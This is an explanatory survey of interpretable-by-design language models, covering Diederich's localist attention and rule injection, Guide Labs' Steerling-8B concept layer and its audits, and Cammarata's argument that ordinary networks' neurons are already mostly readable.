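Medical guidelines and financial regulations change, and training a large model again for every change would be expensive. Diederich proposes a system with four parts:

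- A rule store keeps each version of each rule in formal logic, with its priority and a record of how well the model has complied. It also handles conflicts between rules.
- A constraint compiler works out which blocks a rule concerns, selects anchors, sets larger target margins for more critical rules and calculates the penalties.
- An injection module adds the new penalties to the loss while training continues.
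- An external checker translates the model's answers into logic and tests them against the rules. If there are too many violations, the system strengthens the penalties or refines the rules.

The recruitment paper adds a penalty for breaking a rule:

rule penalty = γ × (1 − average satisfaction)

Suppose the rule is that the chatbot must advise emergency care for chest pain, and γ is 5. An average satisfaction of 0.8 adds 1.0 to the loss, and 0.95 adds 0.25. For gradient descent, satisfaction must be a smooth score, and Diederich does not specify how to calculate one from a chatbot's free text.

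He calls this "hot reloading" and says that it works without interrupting training. It avoids restarting training, but the model still needs further training steps before a new rule changes its weights. A hospital would presumably want to test the altered model before using it.

The earlier work on prompts used the same term for something closer to an instant update, in which a new rule takes effect on the next turn and no weights change. A program tests the current rules, inserts them into the prompt between fixed delimiters, lets the model answer and passes the answer to a checker. It reinserts the rules before every turn or tool use because Diederich expects their influence to fade in a long conversation, which would make them easier for an attacker to override.

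Both systems rely heavily on the checker. If the chatbot writes "I'd get that looked at soon", the checker must determine whether this counts as advising emergency care. A mistake in translating the sentence into logic could let a dangerous answer through, even if the attention patterns followed the blocks closely.

### Recruiting new blocks

Listing every block in advance requires complete knowledge of the field. Having too many blocks fragments the data, while having too few makes each one too coarse to be informative. Diederich, who published a book on recruitment learning in 2010, adapts that method so that the system can add blocks as needed.

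The system treats widely spread attention as a sign that a block is missing. It measures the spread by attention entropy, H, using natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat instead of the bit. Attention spread evenly over a block's anchors has an entropy of ln|A|, where |A| is the number of anchors. Entropy beyond this, plus a tolerance ε, has an extra cost:

penalized entropy = H + c₁ × max(0, H − ln|A| − ε)²

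The system recruits a block if

average fall in penalized entropy > ln|A_new| + c₂|A_new| + θ

The right-hand side is the price of the new block, which rises with its number of anchors. The threshold θ makes the system slower to recruit. The algorithm has five main steps:

1. Find the "confused" tokens, whose attention entropy exceeds ln|A| + ε. If there are none, stop.
2. Group these tokens by their patterns of shared attention, using a method called spectral clustering.
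3. Estimate how much a new block for one group would lower the penalized entropy.
4. Choose the tokens with the lowest entropy within the group as anchors.
5. Multiply the estimated fall by the share of all tokens that are confused, and recruit the block if the result exceeds its price.

Suppose that 20% of tokens are confused, with an entropy of 4 nats each, and that a new block would reduce this to 1.2 nats. The old and new blocks each have three anchors, and ε = 0.2, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5. The penalized entropy of a confused token falls from 11.3 to 1.2, which is an average fall of 2.02 nats over all tokens. The system recruits the block because this exceeds the required 1.90. Without the squared term, the average fall would be only 0.56 nats, and the system would not recruit the block.

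Diederich presents the criterion as a balance between the complexity of the model and how efficiently it encodes the data. But the data term measures how widely attention is spread, not how well the model predicts, so a head that usefully gathers information from a whole conversation would score badly. The algorithm also doesn't name the groups of tokens it returns, so a person still has to read each group and decide what, if anything, it stands for.

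### Recruiting whole models

The same procedure can add an entire specialized language model. A router assigns each available model a probability of being the right one for an input. If the probabilities are widely spread, the system identifies the most likely domain and, if no model specializes in it, estimates whether a new specialist would help enough to justify adding it. If the probability is concentrated on one model, the system looks for confused tokens in the current model and considers adding a block there.

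Diederich says the threshold for adding a new model should be 50 to 200 times the threshold for adding a new block, so that the system tries blocks first. His settings for localist mode, 50 and 0.5, give a ratio of 100, but his settings for distributed mode, 200 and 5, give a ratio of 40, which is below that range.

He illustrates the process with an imaginary healthcare system. It starts with one general model, which has an α of 2 and blocks for symptoms, treatments and anatomy. In month 3, radiology questions produce high perplexity, so the system recruits a radiology model with an α of 10 and four blocks: types of imaging, anatomical locations, findings and measurements. In month 6, questions about drug interactions lead it to recruit a pharmacology model with an α of 8. In month 12, the radiology model needs to cover more, so the system adds blocks to it instead of recruiting another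 model. The system ends with three models and 12 blocks. The blocks in the example have meaningful names, but the algorithm does not supply these, and someone would still have to train the new models.

The router can send each input to one model, blend the answers of several, or let the general model delegate parts of the task. Diederich recommends sending each input to one model where interpretability is critical. When the router blends answers, the models' training signals can interfere with one another, and his guarantees would need larger penalties to compensate.

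### Why not use an existing method?

Researchers already have many ways to explain an ordinary model after training. Diederich objects that these methods describe the model's behaviour but can't change it, whereas his penalties shape the attention patterns as the model learns. He also points to the computation they require. SHAP, for example, runs a model on many altered versions of an input to estimate how much each part matters, and a 512-token medical report could need thousands of runs. Attention weights are available from the original run without further runs, but unlike SHAP, they don't estimate a word's effect on the output.

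Diederich is more favorable to rule extraction, which he regards as complementary to building structure into a model from the start. He discusses work by Friedman and colleagues, who described attention in GPT-2 Small with rules such as "Canadian city speaks to English", with an exception for Montreal.

Sparse attention looks more like Diederich's design, since models such as Longformer and the Sparse Transformer also limit where attention can go. Their designers did this mainly to save computation, and used fixed patterns that ignore meaning. Diederich gives the example of a diagnosis that depends on something in the patient's history 500 tokens earlier. A model with a fixed window of 256 tokens can't attend to it directly, but a localist LLM can, with a penalty. This helps accuracy, but it means an auditor has to check whether attention stayed inside its block. The localist LLM also doesn't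 save any computation.

Mixture-of-experts models send each input to a few specialized subnetworks. Diederich objects that this routing is optimized for performance, so an expert need not correspond to anything a person could name. A locality schedule applies the same λ(ℓ) to every input, which makes it more predictable than a learned router. However, his plan for recruiting whole models reintroduces a learned router, so an auditor of that system would have to examine both the routing and the attention.

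Older neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, are the closest to Diederich's aims. He says that KBANN, C-ILP, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks all need complete retraining when a rule changes. His injection module would be a large practical improvement if it works. AILA adds that purely symbolic systems break down on cases their rules did not anticipate, while a localist LLM could still use what it had learned from data.

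### Medicine, finance and law

Each proposed use splits a job into a part that someone must be able to check and a part that benefits from flexibility. In medicine, Diederich would use localist mode for diagnostic reasoning and checking drug interactions, and distributed mode for summarizing notes, reviewing literature and predicting outcomes. He expects the localist parts to help with approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and with CE marking in Europe.

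A trading system would use distributed attention to interpret the news and localist attention to enforce position limits and detect wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to create a false impression of activity. For credit scoring, he says that localist attention would show which features mattered, as fair-lending rules require. But attention to an applicant's income would not establish that the decision ignored ethnicity, because income can contain information about ethnicity.

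Legal work seems to suit the design better. Contracts are already divided into clauses, so the blocks would have boundaries and names lawyers recognize, and a lawyer could quickly check whether an extracted term came from the right clause. Diederich suggests high locality for interpreting statutes and lower locality for arguing from precedent, where useful analogies may come from anywhere. He also proposes uses in autonomous vehicles and in weapons systems, where localist modules would handle the rules of engagement.

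### What exists so far

Diederich has tested only part of this design.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Block penalties with a single dial | Tested on a two-layer model with about 23 million parameters |
| Penalty on cross-block attention, rising with depth | Tested on GPT-2 Small |
| Blocks found by similarity | Tested on GPT-2 Small |
| Blocks for named categories, such as diseases | Specified only |
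| Turning the dial on a trained model | Proposed only |
| Rule store, compiler, injection module and checker | Specified only |
| Recruitment of blocks and models | Specified only |

For the two-layer model, Diederich used fixed blocks of five tokens to isolate the effect of the dial. The boundaries don't depend on meaning, so they could easily separate "chest" from "pain". To measure prediction, he trained a separate model for each of five dial settings, so those results don't show that one trained model can move between modes. In the GPT-2 experiments, he also fixed each schedule during training, and he left adjusting the dial during use to future work.

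Nobody has yet shown a localist LLM following a rule about chest pain, or adopting a new rule while deployed. Diederich has published a small reference implementation, which he describes as conceptual, and asks readers to contact him about the training software. Patents are pending. No published work from 2026, by him or anyone else, appears to use the design.

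## Models that compute their output from named concepts

A localist LLM restricts where attention goes, but not what the model does with the information that attention collects. Another family of designs adds a constraint just before the output, where a concept layer converts the model's internal state into scores for named concepts. The model then computes its token scores from these concept scores. If the healthcare chatbot has a high score for chest pain when it writes "ambulance", anyone can calculate how much chest pain added to that word's score.

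The main example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which diagrams the model's architecture, calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Guide Labs itself produced the benchmark scores, interpretability measures and human ratings that it has published for the model.

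### The case for building concepts in

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling, opens by criticizing the practice of explaining models after training. A small trained classifier may detect "chest pain" in an ordinary model's internal state almost perfectly, even if the model doesn't use that information when it answers. In a model whose output is a sum of concept contributions, the concept scores are part of the calculation by construction.

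Guide Labs also argues that separate training runs can produce models with nearly the same accuracy that work quite differently inside, so an explanation of one model may not apply to its replacement. Steerling's list of named concepts was fixed before training began. A hospital that moved to a newer version with the same list would find an entry for chest pain in both versions, but would still have to check that the two entries respond to the same things.

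The company sets five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- The quantities named in an explanation take part in producing the output.
- The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes one of them.
- The model met changes of that kind during training.
- Each label accurately describes its quantity.
- The named quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

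Arithmetic can guarantee that concepts enter the output and that a change at the last step has a predictable effect, but not that a concept's label is accurate. Guide Labs doesn't claim that every neuron or attention head is understandable, and the layers that compute the concept scores are those of an ordinary transformer.

### Splitting the internal state

Steerling has 32 such layers. Its concept module sits between the last of them and the output, and holds about 4% of the parameters. Steerling is a diffusion model, so in training it learns to fill in tokens that have been replaced with a mask, rather than simply to predict the next token. In use, it fills in blocks of 64 tokens, several tokens at a time, and each block can draw on the earlier ones.

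Call the list of 4,096 numbers that the last layer produces for one position h. The concept module splits it into three:

h = known part + discovered part + residual part

The known part covers 33,732 concepts that had labels before training. A small network gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and each concept has its own learned direction, another list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's score. The discovered part works the same way, but its 101,196 concepts develop during training and nobody names them in advance. The residual part is what remains of h after subtracting the other two parts. At each position, the released model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts, so an auditor has at most 160 entries to read instead of about 135,000.

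The residual is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts, so the three parts always add up to h, even if the concepts are bad. One could split an ordinary model's state just as exactly using random directions. Unless someone edits a concept, Steerling's output head receives the same numbers as it would without the split. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts matter. Training has to make the named parts large and their labels accurate.

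*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a stricter version with no residual part, so everything had to pass through a known or discovered concept. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. They were tested on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage and on which random guessing would get 25%. Accuracy levelled off at around 31% without the residual part and 36% with it, and the company kept the residual part.

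### One token score, taken apart

A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's weights in the unembedding matrix, so it splits the same way as h:

token score = known contribution + discovered contribution + residual contribution

A single concept contributes its own score multiplied by the dot product of its direction with the token's weights. Suppose that the chatbot is choosing between "ambulance" and "pharmacy", with these invented numbers:

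| | "ambulance" | "pharmacy" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Discovered concepts | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Residual part | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Token score | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

Known concepts supply 45% of the score for "ambulance", discovered concepts 36%, and the residual part, which lies outside any concept, 19%. By Guide Labs' measure, 81% of the score comes from concepts, but that includes the discovered concepts, which had no label before training.

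The choice of word depends on the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the softmax unchanged. "Ambulance" leads by 0.3, but without the residual part the two words would tie at 3.4. A fairly small unlabelled share can decide the answer, so an auditor should decompose the gap between the chosen word and its rivals as well as the winning score.

For a longer text, the program adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model's reply discusses risk and diversification. "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed most, as one would hope. The top five also included "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address", which presumably reflect the reply's numbered list and the word "you". These two concepts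 explain the form of the reply better than its advice.

### Where the labels come from

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline called Atlas. An existing language model, Mistral Small, generated about 10 to 15 tags for each of 44 million short passages. This produced 14 million different tags, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident". A program grouped them into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that Mistral Small had rated as incoherent. Mistral Small then gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description, and further rounds merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 subject-matter concepts. Guide Labs added about 130 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, and trained a separate annotator model to apply the whole list to 11 billion passages.

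The list of concepts reflects the training text. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%, or about 2,700. A hospital might easily need a distinction that the list doesn't include.

Guide Labs checked the names of a small sample of concepts. Nine people saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, but not the concepts' names, and wrote their own names for the concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses, and that the words were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The machine's names averaged 3.98 and the human names 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

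These ratings are decent evidence that the names fit their word lists, at least for one concept in a thousand. They don't measure whether the annotator applied the names to the right passages. Guide Labs had a language model judge that on new passages, and it rated the relevance of the annotator's choices at 2.94 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the concepts that came directly from the tags. Steerling learned from the annotator's choices, so its training labels were fairly noisy.

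### Four losses

Three extra terms join the prediction loss during the main training run, all with equal weight:

total loss = prediction loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The concept loss ties the scores to their labels. Atlas labels whole passages, so a label shows that chest pain comes up somewhere but not at which word. Steerling therefore combines a concept's scores at the individual tokens, kₜ, into one probability for the passage:

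P(concept appears in the passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93 that the concept appears in the passage. The loss is then low if the passage has the label and high if it doesn't. One strong score is enough to make the probability high, but many weak scores can also do this. A score of 0.02 at each of 150 tokens gives a probability of 0.95, and no token stands out as the place where the concept appears.

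The reconstruction loss keeps the residual part small. It subtracts from h the known part that the correct labels would give, and trains the discovered part to match what is left. The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that a discovered concept does not become an unlabeled copy of a known one, such as chest pain. It detects only linear relationships, which are the ones that matter for adding up contributions, but the two parts could still share information in nonlinear ways.

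Guide Labs added two further safeguards. For part of training, a program often replaces the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, partly to prevent concept leakage, in which one concept's score also carries information about another. Training also randomly removes some of the residual part so that the model learns not to depend on it.

The known and discovered parts still began to overlap in the last third of the main training run, as shown by a sharp rise in the independence loss. Guide Labs attributes this to a schedule that was masking most of the text by then and to less frequent use of the correct labels. A second, shorter training stage with a modified loss reduced the overlap by 19%.

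### The price in ability

The main run processed 1.2 trillion tokens on 320 Nvidia A100 chips in about 21 days, and the second stage added 150 billion tokens. Together they took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Guide Labs compares the resulting model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. One of these benchmarks is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the last column shows the averages without it.

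| Model | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling scores within about 10% of these six models on average, and that they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The 10% figure is correct for the six models' average score of 57.8, but Steerling is 23% below the best of them. None of the six is newer than early 2025. Steerling leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of its GSM8K score, which rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during the second stage, after Guide Labs added more mathematics to the training text.

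This table can't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training text and in how they generate. A fairer test is to train pairs of small models on the same text, one with the concept module and one without. Ismail and colleagues did this at three sizes and found that the accuracy curves of each pair almost overlapped. They described interpretability as a "fixed tax", meaning a small loss that does not grow with scale. Guide Labs reached the same conclusion in a larger set of experiments, for models that predict the next token and for diffusion models.

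In that larger set, the ordinary models used at most about 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/760 of what Steerling used. Guide Labs extrapolated from its small concept models to Steerling's scale and predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse but close enough that the trend is reasonably predictable. The projection covers only models with concepts, however, so it doesn't measure how well an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have done with the same training.

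### How much passes through the concepts

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts carry, Guide Labs ignores the signs of the three contributions:

concept share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

On text held back from training, the average share was 85.1% after the main run and 87.6% after the second stage. Results from the small models had suggested 91.9%. The measure combines known and discovered concepts, so a model could reach 87.6% even if most of its prediction passed through unnamed concepts.

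Ignoring signs can also overstate the concepts' share. If known concepts contribute 3.0 to a token's score, discovered concepts −2.0 and the residual part 0.5, the total is 1.5. The residual part makes up a third of that total, but the formula gives a concept share of 91%.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives more direct evidence. When the company removed the residual part from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. This is compatible with the damage it found when it trained small models without a residual part, since a model may need that part while it learns and rely on it much less afterwards. The announcement also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, which means roughly that, given one passage that contains a concept and one that doesn't, the model scores the first higher about 96% of the time. The labels for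 this test come from another model, Atlas, so the figure measures how well Steerling agrees with Atlas.

The concepts in this model must have some effect on its output, because their contributions are terms in the sum. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that training scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. A better-founded concern is that a score can affect the output through information its label doesn't cover.

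### Switching concepts on and off

The same sum makes editing simple in principle. Suppose chest pain has a concept score of 0.8 and contributes 1.2 of the 4.2 points for "ambulance" and 0.3 of the 3.9 for "pharmacy". Setting its score to zero lowers "ambulance" to 3.0 and "pharmacy" to 3.6, so "pharmacy" now scores higher. The program must keep the residual part fixed during the edit. If it recalculated the residual part by subtraction, the missing points would reappear there and the edit would have no effect.

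To steer whole passages, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the internal state at a chosen earlier layer and every layer after it, at all positions the model has yet to fill in. The later layers respond to the change, so the exact sum no longer predicts the effect. Hewitt (2026) gives a reason for caution about such methods in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In common language models, he found a single direction that steered towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths.

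After the main run, steering Steerling worked poorly. Guide Labs tested steering with 72 randomly chosen concepts and had Mistral Small give each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for writing quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
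| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, which Guide Labs links to rarer concepts. The model had not been trained with injected directions, so the second stage included four short phases in which a program injected concepts and the loss rewarded the model for activating them and for using words typical of them. This improved both scores. Even so, steering only matched the results of describing the concept in a prompt to the earlier, weaker checkpoint. Steering expressed concepts more strongly but produced worse prose. The model used as the judge had also named the concepts, which may have made its scores more favorable.

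Suppressing a concept can also make some words more likely. A concept's direction raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others, so subtracting it raises the scores it had lowered. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, "ISBN" and "Publisher" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Guide Labs avoids this by subtracting only the concept's positive effects on word scores.

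Guide Labs sees this as a way to repair a model already in use. In its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), an auditor finds the concepts behind a harmful output, in this case instructions for making explosive devices, and suppresses those concepts. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an apparently independent study, tested repairs of this general kind on Steerling and on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Steerling, it replaced the concept scores with chosen values. According to the study's subtitle, mechanistic methods cannot correct a language model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. The study describes all 33,732 of Steerling's known concepts as medical, but Guide Labs classes only 8% of them that way. A failure to correct a medical error could therefore mean either that the list lacked the right concept or that changing a concept doesn't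 work.

### Tracing an answer to training text

Steerling also comes with a tool for searching its training text. While labelling the 11 billion passages, the annotator model represented each one as a list of 1,024 numbers, which Guide Labs stored in a compressed index of about 808 gigabytes. To trace a passage of output, the tool averages Steerling's internal state over the passage, uses a small trained network to convert the result into the index's format, and returns the closest matches with their source addresses. For the question about savings and stocks, the tool found passages about investment risk with similarity scores of 0.96.

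Guide Labs' technical report states that this measures similarity, not cause. A passage can closely resemble an answer without having influenced it, and establishing influence would require estimating how the model would have turned out without that passage. The company's announcements are worded less carefully. The release post describes the tool as tracing output to the training data that "drove" it, and the alignment post refers to documents that "shaped" it.

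The similarity claim also has a gap. The report argues that similarity is meaningful when it reflects the model's own representation, which happens automatically if the same network makes the predictions and indexes the text. But the annotator built this index, so the small conversion network has to connect the annotator's representation to the model's. When Guide Labs looked up 1,000 passages already in the index, 96.8% appeared among their own ten closest matches. This shows that compression did little harm to the search, but the test doesn't involve Steerling's output. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice about chest pain, the tool could suggest where to start looking for a bad source, but someone would still have to establish that the source was responsible.

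### Three other designs

Steerling builds on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. Sun and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2025 with concept bottleneck LLMs, which place a layer of concept scores before the output. Each model's concepts come from ChatGPT and suit a single task. According to Guide Labs, the concepts for sorting news stories include world, sport, business and technology news. Guide Labs considers such labels high quality but the sets far too narrow for a model that learns from the whole web. A narrow set could be an advantage for a medical chatbot with one well-defined job, because the list would be short enough for a few doctors to check every concept by hand.

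The *Prototype Transformer*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces self-attention with learned vectors called prototypes, which gather information from the text over different ranges. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention. During training, some prototypes come to represent concepts that a person can name, such as "woman", without anyone assigning them meanings beforehand. The paper reports that editing a prototype can change the model's behaviour in a targeted way. It also reports that the model scales well with size and data and performs well at text generation and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Unlike a concept layer, the design doesn't make the output a sum of labelled contributions.

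OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, have no concept list either. Training forces nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers then search for the small circuit that performs a simple task and work out what its parts do.

| Design | Component to inspect | When it gets its label |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, known concepts | Concept score and its direction | Before training |
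| Steerling-8B, discovered concepts | Concept score and its direction | After training, if someone names it |
| Concept bottleneck LLM | Score for a task-specific concept | Before the concept layer is trained |
| Prototype Transformer | Prototype vector | After training |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Small circuit of neurons and connections | After training |

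## The view that ordinary models already contain readable units

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in modern language models already have one main function that a person can describe, so researchers can study the network directly. He calls this a working hypothesis. It contradicts the belief behind Diederich's penalties and Steerling's concept layer, which is that training leaves an ordinary model too tangled for anyone to read. The essay attracted a lot of attention, partly because Cammarata had co-written some of the papers that persuaded the field of that belief.

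### Five symptoms in two neurons

Those papers described polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions, and that unrelated concepts can overlap because they rarely occur at the same time.

Astral Codex Ten's 2023 explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could hold five concepts. The healthcare chatbot could use the same arrangement for chest pain, fever, rash, cough and nausea. Each symptom would be a direction in the space of the two neurons, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle in that order. To read a symptom, the network would take the dot product of the neurons' values with that symptom's direction.

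| Symptoms the user has | Chest pain | Fever | Rash | Cough | Nausea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Chest pain and rash | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When the user has one symptom, the correct reading is clearly the highest. When the user has both chest pain and a rash, the highest reading is for fever, which the user doesn't have. The arrangement uses three fewer neurons but works only if the symptoms rarely occur together, much like the shared codes that Hinton and colleagues proposed for words.

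In small artificial models, the most common and most important features get their own neurons, while rarer features share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for this pattern in full language models and found clear examples of both dedicated and shared neurons. A feature's importance here means how much it helps the model predict text. A rare symptom could matter greatly to a hospital but barely affect the model's loss, so it would probably share neurons with other features.

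### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right account, an auditor should inspect directions instead of neurons, and someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes a layer's values x, converts them into a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + s Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes a poor copy of x, and the second penalizes active features, so training favours copies that use only a few. In the chatbot example, a successful autoencoder would learn five features, one for each symptom.

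It still couldn't resolve the confusion in the table, because chest pain and rash together produce exactly the same two values as fever at a strength of 0.62. The true answer needs two features at full strength, so its penalty would be 2s, while the penalty on the wrong answer would be only 0.62s.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They had rated the neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The autoencoder's features looked much clearer, and one seemed to represent God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. It also reports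 that the features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies.

Sparse autoencoders have since become one tool among several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) further weakened the case for them by finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues then traced circuits through the neurons, which does not require a second network.

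### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers treated it as evidence that networks combine concepts arbitrarily.

Cammarata looked at the same grid of images again for a single feature they might have in common. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car. This explanation can be tested on other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it fires for V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.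 Cat legs are harder to explain this way, but the V shape clearly accounts for more cases than "cats and cars".

The neuron is now easier to describe, but not much more useful to an auditor. A neuron that responds to V shapes can't establish whether the model detected a cat. In Plaut and McClelland's terms, the code is localist for V shapes and distributed for cats. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general kind, each responding to a pose that different objects can share.

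Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a group of dog neurons for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) is an earlier result that is harder to reconcile with his view. It used sparse autoencoders on the same model and found curve detectors that were not visible among the model's neurons. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. A network can have neurons that are individually easy to describe and still hold concepts that have no neuron of their own.

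### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most neurons that look mixed as the result of recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern, then extends to a related one, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined two unrelated things. Cammarata followed neurons during training, when each step still looks reasonable.

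thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes another case. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. Cammarata expected this to be an arbitrary mixture at last. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr".

A network with too few neurons should start putting unrelated things together under superposition, but merge related ones under recursive generalization. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. This is probably his best evidence against superposition, although it comes from an image model.

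He had also changed the architecture first. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were readable. He judges that 99–100% of them are readable in a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn, without considering readability. The claim that models are "already clean" therefore applies more to modern networks than to all networks, and a designer's choices can evidently make a large difference to readability.

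### Neurons with two poles

For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Many recent models, including Qwen's, compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, a gate g and a second input u:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore have opposite effects on the residual stream and can have different meanings.

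Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", but only when the neuron's activation is negative. It does this both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

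### The audits

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata started a project that used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and a program scored the predictions against the real values. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Cammarata has now examined a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model with current AI tools, and he estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

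His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model, give higher figures:

| Finding | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi also points out. Both audits examined GPT-2 XL, so the neurons can't have changed between them, and a sample of 500 gives a sampling error of only about four percentage points. The increase must therefore come from better tools, a looser criterion, or both. The 2023 audit required an explanation to predict activations numerically, while the new one required a neuron to have one main meaning, which is a matter of judgement. Scoring the new explanations by the old method would show how much of the increase comes from better tools.

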